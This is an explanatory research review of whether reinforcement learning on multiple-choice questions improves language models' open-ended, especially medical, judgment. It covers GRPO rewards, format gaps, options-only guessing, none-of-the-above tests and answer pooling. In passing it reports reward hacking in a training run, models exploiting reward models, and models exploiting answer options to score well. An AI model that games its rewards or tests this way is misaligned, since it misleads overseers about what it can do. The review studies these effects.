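# Does reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions improve open-ended judgment?

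## What is trained, and what would count as transfer?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on questions whose final answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to each question, the program marks them right or wrong, and the training makes the right ones more probable. Many of the questions come from multiple-choice exams, because a program can easily compare a single letter with an answer key. But most people who consult a language model describe a symptom or a decision they have to make and ask what to do, without giving it a list of answers to choose from. Whether training a model to choose the right letter also improves its answers to these open-ended questions is an empirical question, and much of the evidence comes from medicine.

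### One question in three forms

*Med-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes a typical training question from MedQA, a collection of medical board exam questions. A 23-year-old woman who is 22 weeks pregnant has had burning on urination for a day, with no fever and no tenderness over the kidneys. The model has to choose the best treatment from five antibiotics (ampicillin, ceftriaxone, ciprofloxacin, doxycycline, nitrofurantoin) and "none of the above", and output one letter. The correct answer, called the key, is E, nitrofurantoin. The description of the patient and the question together are the stem, the listed answers are the options, and the wrong options are the distractors.

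Without the list of options, the same stem calls for a short free-form answer, meaning a word, number or phrase that the model must produce itself. This is harder because there are no options to eliminate. Doctors usually avoid ciprofloxacin and doxycycline in pregnancy, so a reader who knows only that can cross out two of the listed options without thinking about the infection. The open question also has more than one acceptable answer, because fosfomycin and cefalexin are also accepted treatments for a bladder infection in pregnancy and nothing in the stem rules them out.

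A doctor or a patient would more likely ask how to manage the case. A good reply runs to several paragraphs and includes a drug, dose and duration, a question about allergies, a request for a urine culture, and the symptoms that should bring the woman back quickly. Two competent doctors could write different plans and both be right. Open-ended judgment means producing a diagnosis, plan or piece of advice without being given options, including in tasks like this one that have several acceptable answers.

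### How the training works

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open language models. Before then, developers mostly used a reward model, a separate model that learns from human preferences to score a whole response. *Tulu 3* replaced it with a verification function, a program that returns a fixed positive reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise. The training set had roughly 30,000 prompts and included math problems and instructions that a program can check, such as formatting constraints, but no multiple-choice exams.

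The reward function for multiple-choice data is very simple. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, write the model's output as a pair (*c*, *a*), where *c* is the chain of reasoning and *a* is the option it ends on. The reward is 1 if *a* is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of *c*. Zhang and colleagues add a reward of −1 for any response that breaks the required layout.

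Something then has to turn these marks into a change in the model. A common choice is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model samples a group of answers to one question, the checker gives each answer a reward *rᵢ*, and the algorithm computes an advantage for each:

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

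The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Clipping limits the size of each update, and many versions add a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

Suppose the model answers the question about the pregnant woman eight times. Two answers end in E, the correct option, and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) divides by the group size when computing the standard deviation, which here gives √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each correct answer therefore gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.43 ≈ −0.58. If six of the eight answers are correct later in training, each correct answer gets 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. Training therefore reinforces a correct answer more strongly when the model rarely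 gets the question right.

When all eight answers earn the same reward, the advantage is zero (*RePO*, 2025), so the model learns nothing from the question in that round. Developers filter their data to avoid this. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) dropped every question that the model answered correctly on all attempts, and *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), a later version that also handles images and sound, kept only those with a success rate below 0.8 over eight attempts. In practice, groups are often larger than eight. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, and 16 has since become common.

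The outcome-based version of GRPO gives the same advantage to every token of an answer, including both the reasoning and the letter. If one of the two E answers was based on a sound comparison of the drugs and the other on a false belief about one of them, both would still get an advantage of 1.73.

### Why developers use multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions are attractive for training partly because their answers are cheap to check and partly because so many questions are available. *StructVRM* (2025), which trains models on questions with images, describes the rule-based check as cheap, deterministic and free of noise. MedQA alone has 10,178 training questions, and *G3PO* (2026) drew on a set of 23,500 from the training portions of several medical collections. When exams don't supply enough questions, developers generate more. *Nemotron 3 Nano* used 135,000 multiple-choice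 questions on scientific and technical subjects, written from reference documents. This was the largest set in its RLVR mixture, ahead of about 121,000 mathematics problems and 22,000 programming tasks.

Multiple choice also lets RLVR cover subjects where answers are otherwise hard to check. A program can test code by running it and can compare two numbers, but it can't easily tell whether a paragraph of biology is correct. *ProfBench* (2025) observes that RLVR in scientific question answering is restricted to questions with one correct answer, which in practice means multiple choice or a short span of text. The training data for *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, include 22,000 science questions, all multiple-choice with four to eight options. Chemistry makes up 46.5% of them and biology 30.7%, while health and medicine are grouped with other subjects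 that together make up 7.3%. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

Developers still train models on multiple-choice questions, but they disagree about whether the format is good for training. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a video reasoning model trained partly on multiple-choice questions about sequences of 64 frames, with a reward of one or zero depending on the option it chose. According to Guo and colleagues, the teams behind Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5 either discarded multiple-choice questions or rewrote them without options, because a model can earn the reward by guessing or by eliminating options. Guo and colleagues prefer to keep the options, arguing that well-made distractors carry expert knowledge about likely mistakes. Zhang and colleagues were unsure at the start whether gains from mathematics would carry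 over to questions with so few possible answers, and they saw some reward hacking in their own run.

### Grading an answer that has no letter

Exact match is the nearest equivalent to checking a letter. The program extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference answer. This suits numbers better than drug names, since "nitrofurantoin" does not match "nitrofurantoin 100 mg twice daily for five days" or a brand name for the same drug. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* chooses a checker for each prompt, using string matching for free-form text, symbolic equivalence for mathematics and letter matching for multiple choice.

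An LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a free-form answer matches the reference or meets some standard, handles variation in wording better than a rule-based checker. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that, over 450 training steps, model-based checkers for science and mathematics questions led to results 2.0% better on average than a rule-based mathematics checker.

Such a judge is much more reliable when it has the reference answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, using mathematics problems that a rule-based checker can grade. They measured each model's agreement with the checker using Scott's π, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. A model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 when matching answers to a reference. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters,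 reached 0.72 when judging correctness without the reference and 0.98 with it. On two general benchmarks, recent models with the reference agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other.

Those results hold for questions specific enough to have one identifiable answer, and Chandak and colleagues filtered their human-graded set to keep only such questions. The question about the pregnant woman might not pass that filter. A matcher given only "nitrofurantoin" as the reference answer could wrongly reject fosfomycin, which would make the model's free-form score too low.

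A management plan has no single reference answer to match. One solution is a rubric, a list of criteria, often written by experts, that a judge uses to score a long answer. A rubric for this case might give credit for an antibiotic that is safe in pregnancy and for a urine culture, and deduct it for doxycycline. The largest medical example that *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) mentions is HealthBench, a benchmark with about 48,000 clinician-written criteria. A reward model can also score a long answer without a reference, but models trained against it learn to exploit it. *DeepSeek-R1* used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of its final reinforcement learning stage, because longer training on them risked this kind of exploitation.

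### Transfer and the format gap

The format gap is one model's multiple-choice accuracy minus its open-ended accuracy on the same questions at one point in time. Transfer is the change in open-ended performance from before to after training on multiple-choice questions. Neither can be inferred from the other.

Suppose a model scores 50% with options and 30% without, a format gap of 20 points. Training on multiple-choice questions raises its score with options to 58%. The table shows three possible post-training scores on the same questions without options.

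| Score without options after training | Format gap after training | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 33 points | −5 points |
| 30% | 28 points | 0 |
| 35% | 23 points | +5 points |

The gap widens in every row, but in the bottom row training still improved unaided answers, just by less than it improved multiple-choice answers. A shrinking gap is no more reliable as a sign of transfer. If the multiple-choice score fell to 35% and the unaided score fell to 25%, the gap would halve to 10 points even though transfer was −5.

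A good result on an unfamiliar exam is not evidence of transfer in this sense either. Zhang and colleagues used RLVR to train a 3-billion-parameter model on MedQA and compared it with a copy given ordinary supervised training on the same question-answer pairs. The RLVR model was about 8 percentage points more accurate on the health questions of MMLU-Pro, which neither model had trained on. That is a gain in generalization, but to another exam in the same multiple-choice format. *G3PO* likewise tested its medical models only on collections of multiple-choice questions, chosen partly because their answers are easy to verify.

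Comparing a model's accuracy without answer options before and after training can still mislead. The starting model in *Med-RLVR* had no training in following instructions, and at first it often failed to give its answer in the required layout. Some of the early improvement in such a case probably comes from learning where to put the answer. Narrow training can distort the comparison in the other direction. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports that training on a single type of task often caused lasting losses on other benchmarks, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which describes training on 21 types together, reports the same problem. If open-ended accuracy falls after training only on multiple-choice questions, the cause may be either the answer options or the narrowness of the training.

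A second training run can separate these explanations. Both runs start from the same model and use the same question stems and training budget. In one run, the model is given the options and rewarded for the letter it picks. In the other, it is given only the stem and rewarded for its free-form answer. The researchers then test both trained models and the starting model on new questions, with and without options. Comparing the trained models with the starting model measures transfer. Comparing the trained models with each other shows whether the options helped or hurt, since any damage from narrow training should affect both.

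Most published training recipes can't show whether reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions improves open-ended judgment, because they mix many datasets. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) makes this criticism in general terms, and instead trains on five datasets one at a time and compares each result with the same base model under the same settings. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) takes a similar approach to a related problem, varying the prompts and the type of reward separately within one recipe.

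Changing only the format is difficult. A stem containing "which of the following" makes no sense without its list, so researchers have to rewrite it or leave it out of both runs. The grader also changes, from a letter check that makes no mistakes to a judge that makes some. Using the same number of samples doesn't guarantee the same amount of learning either. If a model produces the right answer to a hard question unaided only 2% of the time, all the answers in a group of 16 free-form responses will be wrong about 72% of the time, and the group then provides no learning signal. With five options and blind guessing, all 16 will be wrong only about 3% of the time. The multiple-choice run therefore gets many more updates from this question, but they all reward guesses.

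## How do models use the answer options, and how much do they gain?

A model can use a list of options to guess blindly, test each option against the stem, cross out the implausible ones, or work out its own answer and pick the closest option. It takes the elimination shortcut when it reaches the right option by rejecting weak distractors but could not have produced the answer unaided. If these methods account for much of a multiple-choice score, RLVR on such questions will often reward a model for using the list.

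### Removing the options in stages

In *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2026) tested 27 language models on 15 question-answering benchmarks to measure how much the models gain from seeing the answer options. The set included chat models and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. For MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, a program first removed questions whose wording depends on the options, such as those containing "which of the following". The models then answered the remaining questions in several formats.

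| Format | What the model sees | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Stem alone | The question without options | A free-form answer, after reasoning |
| Stem with options | Both from the start | A letter, after reasoning |
| Options alone | The options without the question | A letter, after reasoning |
| Options after reasoning | The stem first, and the options only once it has finished reasoning | A letter, either at once or after reasoning again |
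| None of the above | Options that include "none of the above", which is right for about a quarter of the questions | A letter, after reasoning |

A model that sees the answer options from the start, as in an ordinary exam, can build its whole chain of reasoning around them. If it sees them only after reasoning about the question alone, and must then choose immediately, it can use them only to find its answer or make a quick guess. Showing the options late therefore separates these limited uses from reasoning based on the options.

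The plain format gap counts lucky guesses as a benefit of the options. To take them out, Raman and colleagues compare the multiple-choice score with what the same model would get by answering what it can and guessing the rest:

*E* = (*A*_MC − 1/*k*) − *A*_FT (*k* − 1)/*k*

Here *A*_MC is accuracy with the options, *A*_FT is accuracy on free-form answers, and *k* is the number of options. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly without options. Given four options, it could guess on the other 40% and get a quarter of those right, raising its accuracy to 70%. If it actually scores 90%, the format gap is 30 points, of which guessing explains 10. The formula gives the remaining 20 points: (0.90 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.20.

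Because no model can score above 100%, *E* can't exceed (1 − *A*_FT)(*k* − 1)/*k*. This limit is 30 points for the model in the example. For o3, which answered 77.34% of the questions correctly without options, it is about 17 points with four options. A small *E* for a strong model may therefore mean only that the model had little left to gain.

### How large the gain is

Models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they had to answer without them, and the difference was even larger for reasoning models. o3, whose size OpenAI has not published, must be an exception, because a model that scores 77% without the options can gain at most 23 points. Guessing does not fully explain the gains, since nearly every model did better with the options than guessing would predict. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports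 a similar difference on medical exams, where twelve models scored an average of 31.3 points lower without the options.

Larger reasoning models did not tend to have a higher *E*. Most of the highest values came from models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, and the top three models had fewer than 14 billion. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with the options, so the differences between them came mostly from their free-form scores, where the larger models did better. A small reasoning model can therefore score almost as well as a large one on a multiple-choice exam but do much worse on the same questions without the options.

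One simple explanation for the gain is that a model makes a small error, finds that its result isn't listed, and takes the nearest option. Raman and colleagues checked this on the questions that a model got right with options and wrong without them. For reasoning models, picking the option nearest to the wrong free-form answer accounted for only about 23% of these cases. The share was much higher for some ordinary chat models, at 82% for the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 and 86% for the 12-billion version. Some of the reasoning models' other 77% are probably luck, because a model that solves a question half the time will sometimes fail it without options and solve it with them by chance. But chance also produces the opposite result, so it can't explain an average gap of 30 points.

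The same comparison shows that a wrong letter doesn't reliably reveal the mistake that led to it. If a model calculates 47 and chooses 45 because it is the nearest option, a grader might look for the misconception that the exam's author wrote that distractor to catch, although the model made some other error.

Multiple-choice scores remained a good proxy for free-form performance when models did all their reasoning before the options appeared. Most of the inflation came from reasoning with the options in view, as models usually do in RLVR on multiple-choice questions.

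### Can the grading explain the gap?

Free-form answers are harder to grade than letters. The program used by Raman and colleagues looks for a final answer in a box, which the prompt requests, or else for text after the word "Answer". It then compares numbers after rounding, or simplifies two formulas to see whether they are equal. A model that solves the problem but writes the result in an unexpected form gets no credit. Some questions also have several acceptable answers when the options are removed, as with the antibiotics for the pregnant woman, but only one is marked correct. Both problems lower the free-form score and so exaggerate how much the options help.

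In the worked example, if the program wrongly rejected a tenth of the model's correct free-form answers, a true score of 60% would appear as 54%, and *E* would rise from 20 to 24.5 points. For grading errors to produce an *E* of 20 points when its true value was zero, the observed free-form score of 60% would have to reflect a true score of about 87%, with the program rejecting nearly a third of correct answers. That is possible on a badly formatted benchmark but unlikely across the whole set. Using a language model to match answers to a reference, as Chandak and colleagues propose, would have given a more reliable estimate.

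The format that reveals the options late is a partial check, because the model again returns a letter and the score depends less on the free-form grader. However, some models reached the right answer and then failed to pick the matching option. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 did so in under 1% of cases and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in 67.5%. Raman and colleagues therefore counted a question as solved if the model got it right in either its free-form answer or its later choice. They also subtracted whatever the model could score from the options alone. All but one of the models in this comparison still did better when they saw the stem and options together from the start. This result covers ordinary chat models and the Qwen3 models, whose reasoning the researchers could switch off for the final choice. Other reasoning models, which were free to reason again after seeing the options, did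 better with late options than in the ordinary format, presumably because they could use the options to revise their first attempt.

Strict grading probably enlarges the 30-to-40-point figure, then, but it doesn't account for the direction of the result.

### Answering without the question

An options-only test shows the model the answer options but hides the question. Any score reliably above chance must come from the options themselves or from memory of the exam. In the experiments by Raman and colleagues, the weakest reasoning model on this test beat the strongest ordinary model, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 13 points above chance. Scores relative to chance varied a great deal between benchmarks. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question, all but one of the reasoning models scored above 80%. Models beat chance by the most on benchmarks that began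 as multiple-choice exams. On some benchmarks built by adding generated options to free-form questions, models scored below chance because they followed cues that pointed to the wrong option.

Adding more and harder distractors only somewhat reduced models' ability to answer from the options alone. MMLU has four options per question and its successor MMLU-Pro has ten, so Raman and colleagues put both on a common scale, (*kA* − 1)/(*k* − 1), where *k* is the number of options and *A* is the accuracy from the options alone. Zero means chance and one means a perfect score. A score of 30% with four options and one of 16% with ten both equal about 0.07. On this scale, MMLU-Pro was harder to exploit for nearly all the ordinary models, but most still scored between 0.05 and 0.10. Reasoning models scored higher on MMLU-Pro than ordinary models did on MMLU.

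Replacing the correct option with "none of the above", so that the model must notice that none of the other options is right, had a larger effect. On the options-only test, reasoning models led ordinary ones by 12.63 percentage points. The lead shrank to 5.29 points when "none of the above" was in the list and was sometimes the right answer. This suggests that much of the usable signal comes from the presence of the correct option, since a model can compare it with the others and see which looks most like an answer. But the reasoning models also chose "none of the above" 55.82% of the time, compared with 30.05% for the ordinary models and a true rate of 25%, and their reasoning often treated the question as a trick. Choosing it so often left them fewer questions on which to use other cues, so part of the shrinkage reflects overuse of the new option.

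Later models can also pick correct answers from the options alone. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, used 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examinations for judges. With the options alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 38.3%, where chance is 25%. A model that always favors the same letter can beat chance if that letter is often correct, so Ovcharov also put the options in eight different orders. The model chose correctly in all eight orders on 11.8% of the questions, or about 1,400, whereas random guessing would be expected to do so on about 0.2 questions. Filtering out questions that one model could answer from the options alone gave limited protection against another model. GPT-5.6 still chose correctly on 51.5% of the questions that had passed such a filter.

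In the same options-only test on Swiss university law exams, models did no better than guessing. Ovcharov used 1,655 four-option questions from LEXam in which the stem lists numbered statements and every option refers to them, such as "ii and iii". Without the stem, GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8%, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The options alone contain no legal claims to evaluate. Once the stem is visible, however, a model that knows statement i is false can still eliminate every option that includes it.

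### Is options-only success cheating?

Chandak and colleagues treat choosing the right option without seeing the question as a shortcut, and they found that the rankings of several models change when the models have to write their own answers. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2026), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, argue that some of this success is legitimate and compare it to an informed guess by a student with partial knowledge.

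In one study, 12 models answered 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU, and SuperGPQA (graduate level). Each model answered with the question visible and with only the answer options visible, both with and without written reasoning. All 12 beat chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was visible, but in only 15 of 36 when it was hidden. Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer raised its options-only score only slightly. On SuperGPQA, a few models did about as well with the question hidden as with it visible when they answered without reasoning, and reasoning widened the difference.

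This seems to conflict with the clear lead of reasoning models in Raman and colleagues' study, but that study compared different models, which also differ in their training data and general ability. Balepur and colleagues mostly switched reasoning on and off within one model. The reasoning models' lead may therefore come more from what they learned in training than from the extra thinking during the test. Comparing different models also can't show whether they learned it through reinforcement learning. The DeepSeek-R1 models in the set, for example, are distilled versions, which learned by imitating a larger model's reasoning.

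In a small preliminary experiment, Balepur and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in two ways, by supervised training on the correct answers and by GRPO. Both versions beat chance on the options-only test, and GRPO had no large advantage over supervised training. This is some evidence that reinforcement learning is not especially prone to teach models to answer from the options alone, though it comes from one small model.

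One researcher read 180 chains of reasoning from three models that had answered ARC questions with the question text hidden, and classified their strategies. A colleague independently labeled 20 of the chains, with 93% agreement. The models recalled facts about individual options, discarded false statements, noticed that several options belonged to one category, and guessed what the question must have been. They also used superficial cues. For example, one model picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Such cues were more common in failures than in successes.

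The models' guesses at the missing questions are the best evidence for the charitable reading. When a model chose the correct answer, its guess matched the original question's meaning in 83% of cases on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% when it chose wrongly. None of the guesses repeated the original word for word. Balepur and colleagues still can't rule out that the models had seen some of these questions in training, which would also make them easier to reconstruct.

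These findings depend on the written reasoning being informative about how the model chose, which Balepur and colleagues checked in three ways. Models usually kept their answer when asked to reason, and GPT-5 could predict the chosen option from the reasoning with over 90% accuracy. On 42 questions with altered options, such as a duplicate of the correct one, the models always either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration. These checks show that the reasoning is consistent with the choice but don't prove that it caused the choice, so the researchers call the reasoning soft evidence.

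One of their examples shows how a superficial cue can lead a model to the correct answer. The question is which item would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that releases heat), and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. With the question hidden, Gemini 2.5 Pro still chose the car engine, because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle as the new odd one out.

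Balepur and colleagues argue convincingly that a model's accuracy when it sees only the answer options is not enough to show that the model or the benchmark is flawed. For transfer to open-ended questions, however, whether a strategy is legitimate matters less than whether it works without a list of options. Inferring a hidden question from four options takes skill, but a patient who describes a symptom supplies the question and no options. Recalling facts and rejecting false claims are more likely to transfer, because a doctor also has to consider and reject possible diagnoses, although the doctor must think of those diagnoses first.

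A model that can pick the right answer with the question hidden may not use the same methods when it can see the question. Balepur and colleagues also read what the models wrote when they could see the same questions. The models still eliminated options and recalled facts, but they usually used superficial cues after solving the problem, to check the result.

### Choosing the least incorrect option

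A model can pick the right letter while being wrong about the other options. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, took questions that a model had answered correctly in every order of the options, which ruled out a preference for a particular letter as the explanation. They then presented each option separately and asked the model whether it was a correct answer. On MMLU questions, Llama 3 70B accepted 97.2% of the correct options but rejected only 41.7% of the wrong ones. GPT-4o accepted 95.1% and rejected 73.0%.

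Wang and colleagues conclude that models may choose the option they rank highest without judging the others to be wrong. In the case of the pregnant woman, a model could earn full reward by ranking nitrofurantoin first, and still answer yes when a user asks whether ciprofloxacin would be suitable. A general tendency to say yes would produce similar results, and the experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

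Other tests by Wang and colleagues also suggest hidden knowledge, with varying strength. When the models had chosen a wrong option and then had to mark every correct option, they included the right one in 79% to 94% of cases. When the researchers replaced a model's wrong choice with meaningless characters, the model found the right answer 31% to 58% of the time. Guessing among the three remaining options would succeed 33% of the time, so the lower results are no better than chance.

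Replacing the correct answer with "none of the above" tests more sharply whether models rank the options, because a model that always picks the best available option will then pick a wrong one. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o chose "none of the above" on about 60% of these questions and Llama 3 70B on fewer than 25%, although both had answered the original questions correctly with the options in every order.

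Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, repeated the substitution with 28 models on MMLU. Average accuracy was 73.8% on the original questions and 35.0% when "none of the above" replaced the correct option. When it replaced a distractor instead, accuracy was 67.4%, so the phrase itself did little harm. Accuracy also fell for larger models, with DeepSeek-V3 going from 90.8% to 65.7%. The paper gives two sets of figures for individual subjects, but in both, mathematics has the smallest drop, at 15% to 20%, and business ethics has one of the largest, at about half or more. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model solving a mathematics problem calculates a result first and then finds that it isn't listed, while in business ethics it has to compare the merits of the options, and one of them always comes out best.

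Poor judgment doesn't explain all of the drop. Several models scored below 25%, worse than guessing, which suggests that they avoid "none of the above" whatever the question. Replacing the correct answer with that phrase also makes some questions unfair. If "a fetus" is removed from a list of developmental stages, "an embryo" becomes a defensible choice. Tam and colleagues had GPT-4o screen out such questions, but it agreed with human labelers on only 72.4% of a sample. In an experiment that Tam and colleagues cite, students' average score also fell, from 61.4% to 41.8%, when "none of the above" was correct.

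Tam and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on questions with a "none of the above" option, using direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse responses. Accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when "none of the above" was correct, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was a distractor. Performance on ordinary questions barely changed. The average over the two modified formats improved by about 10 points, so the model got somewhat better at telling when "none of the above" was correct, but much of the 29-point gain came from choosing that option more often.

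More recent reasoning models are better at recognizing when every listed answer is wrong, but they are still unreliable. In the study by Raman and colleagues, the distilled 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 reasoned about the question stem alone before it saw a list of options that included "none of the above". When it chose that option, it was right 85% of the time. But it chose "none of the above" in only 58% of the cases where that was the correct answer, and chose a wrong answer from the list in the other 42%.

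Training for helpfulness may contribute to the problem. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues gave models arithmetic problems, specialist questions and medical decisions for which every listed answer was wrong. Models with alignment training often chose one anyway. Base models, which lack that training, were better at refusing, especially the larger ones.

### Making elimination harder without removing the list

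*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce the benefit of elimination while keeping answers that a program can check. The method, called answer pooling, combines several questions that share a passage, image or topic. All their options go into one shuffled list, and the model must assign a different option to each question. Five questions about a story, with four options each, would share a list of 20 options. An ordinary question about who wrote a letter might include three wrong names that a reader of the story could easily dismiss. In the pool, the model must also rule out the names from the other questions.

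Pooling makes lucky guesses very unlikely. A model that guesses on five separate four-option questions has a one in 1,024 chance of getting them all right. When the 20 options are pooled, the chance falls to one in 1,860,480. In general, it is (*M* − *N*)!/*M*! for *M* options and *N* questions. In principle, pooling doesn't reduce the accuracy of a model that recognizes the correct answer, because that answer is still on the list. Eltahir and colleagues therefore call the difference between ordinary and pooled accuracy the elimination credit.

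They tested 18 models on eight benchmarks, and every model lost accuracy on every benchmark it took. The table gives some of the results.

| Benchmark and model | Ordinary format | Pooled | Elimination credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY (long passages), Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% | 92.3% | 3.2 points |
| QuALITY, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4% | 46.7% | 23.7 points |
| GPQA (graduate science), Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.7% | 81.2% | 7.5 points |
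| MMLU-Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.8% | 88.6% | 1.2 points |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | 42.6% | 25.0% | 17.6 points |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medical images), Qwen3.5-27B | 42.9% | 34.9% | 8.0 points |

Weaker models generally lost more, which changed some rankings. On QuALITY, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b led Gemma 3 12B by 3.5 points in the ordinary format but fell behind it after pooling.

A longer list of options might make questions harder even if elimination played no part. To check, Eltahir and colleagues kept the list at 20 options but replaced every wrong option with the answer to a question about another passage. Five locally run models averaged 75.8% on QuALITY in the ordinary format, 59.6% with the normal pool, and 84.2% with the unrelated options, so they could handle 20 options when the wrong ones were easy to dismiss. Some of the loss with the normal pool may still be unfair, because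 three other models screened the pooled QuALITY questions and flagged 7.5% as having a second option that could also count as correct. This matters most for a model like Gemini 3.8 Flash, which lost only three points.

The strongest models gained least from the options in Eltahir and colleagues' study, while Raman and colleagues found that reasoning models exploit options most. This apparent conflict may reflect different tests. Eltahir and colleagues switched off reasoning wherever they could and measured how well models pick an answer from a longer list, whereas Raman and colleagues let models reason and measured how well they answer without a list. The studies agree that weaker models benefit most from the options. Small reasoning models had the largest gains over free-form answering in Raman and colleagues' study, and small models lost most when Eltahir and colleagues pooled the options.

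Pooling also allows a version of none-of-the-above substitution that doesn't list that phrase as an option. Eltahir and colleagues deleted the answers to two of every five QuALITY questions and told the models to write "none" where no answer was available. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrongly answered 17% of the unanswerable questions, and Qwen3-32B 99%. Accuracy on the remaining questions predicted this error rate poorly. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were both about 75% accurate, but wrongly answered 28% and 70% of the unanswerable questions. In a separate multiple-choice version that listed "none of these" as an option, Qwen3-32B's error rate on unanswerable questions fell from 99% to 52%. On the medical image questions, even Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 54% of those with no answer available.

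A pooled score still measures recognition, because the correct answer is usually in the list. A model with a small elimination credit can pick the right answer from many plausible ones, but it might still fail to think of that answer when it isn't listed.

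## How well do models diagnose when the options are removed?

Medical researchers often test unaided diagnosis by deleting the answer options from an exam question and asking the model to supply its own answer. In the two largest recent studies, average accuracy fell by 20 and 31 percentage points. It is hard to say how much of the fall reflects missing knowledge, because deleting the options can also change how long the model reasons, what the question asks, and how a grader judges the answer.

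### The same exam questions without the list

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal tested twelve models, a smaller and a larger one from each of six developers, on 2,576 medical questions. Of these, 1,273 came from MedQA (the US medical licensing exam), 1,000 from MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams), and 303 from MedBullets (cases written for exam preparation). Every model answered each question once with four options and once without any. Claude Sonnet 5, which was not one of the twelve, was given the question, the correct option's text and the model's answer, and judged whether the answer matched the correct option.

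Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when the options were removed. The last column of the table, calculated from the study's usage records, shows how much less text each model processed per question without them.

| Model | With options | Without options | Drop (points) | Change in tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 65.9% | 23.9 | −70% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77.4% | 49.9% | 27.4 | −52% |
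| Mistral Large 3 | 84.9% | 57.1% | 27.8 | −76% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6% | 60.7% | 28.9 | −25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.9% | 60.0% | 28.9 | −48% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.6% | 58.9% | 29.7 | −35% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.5% | 53.4% | 31.2 | −69% |
| Ministral 8B | 72.6% | 41.2% | 31.3 | −77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 30.1% | 32.6 | −77% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.3% | 46.5% | 36.8 | −91% |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | 48.5% | 37.6 | −89% |
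| MedGemma 4B | 78.8% | 38.8% | 40.0 | −89% |

On MedQA alone, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 94.7% with the options and 76.5% without them. The study's reference score for human experts is 87%, but those experts had the options. Their scores would presumably also fall without the options, so the result doesn't show that doctors diagnose better than the model when neither has them.

The larger model of each pair led the smaller one by an average of 10.1 points with the options and 13.4 without them. Measured in percentage points, small models are therefore closer to large ones on multiple-choice exams than when they answer unaided. The gap does not widen when measured in odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. MedGemma 27B's lead over MedGemma 4B grew from 7.3 points with the options to 9.7 without, but the ratio of their odds fell from 1.67 to 1.49. There is little room for a large lead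 in points when both models score near the top of the scale.

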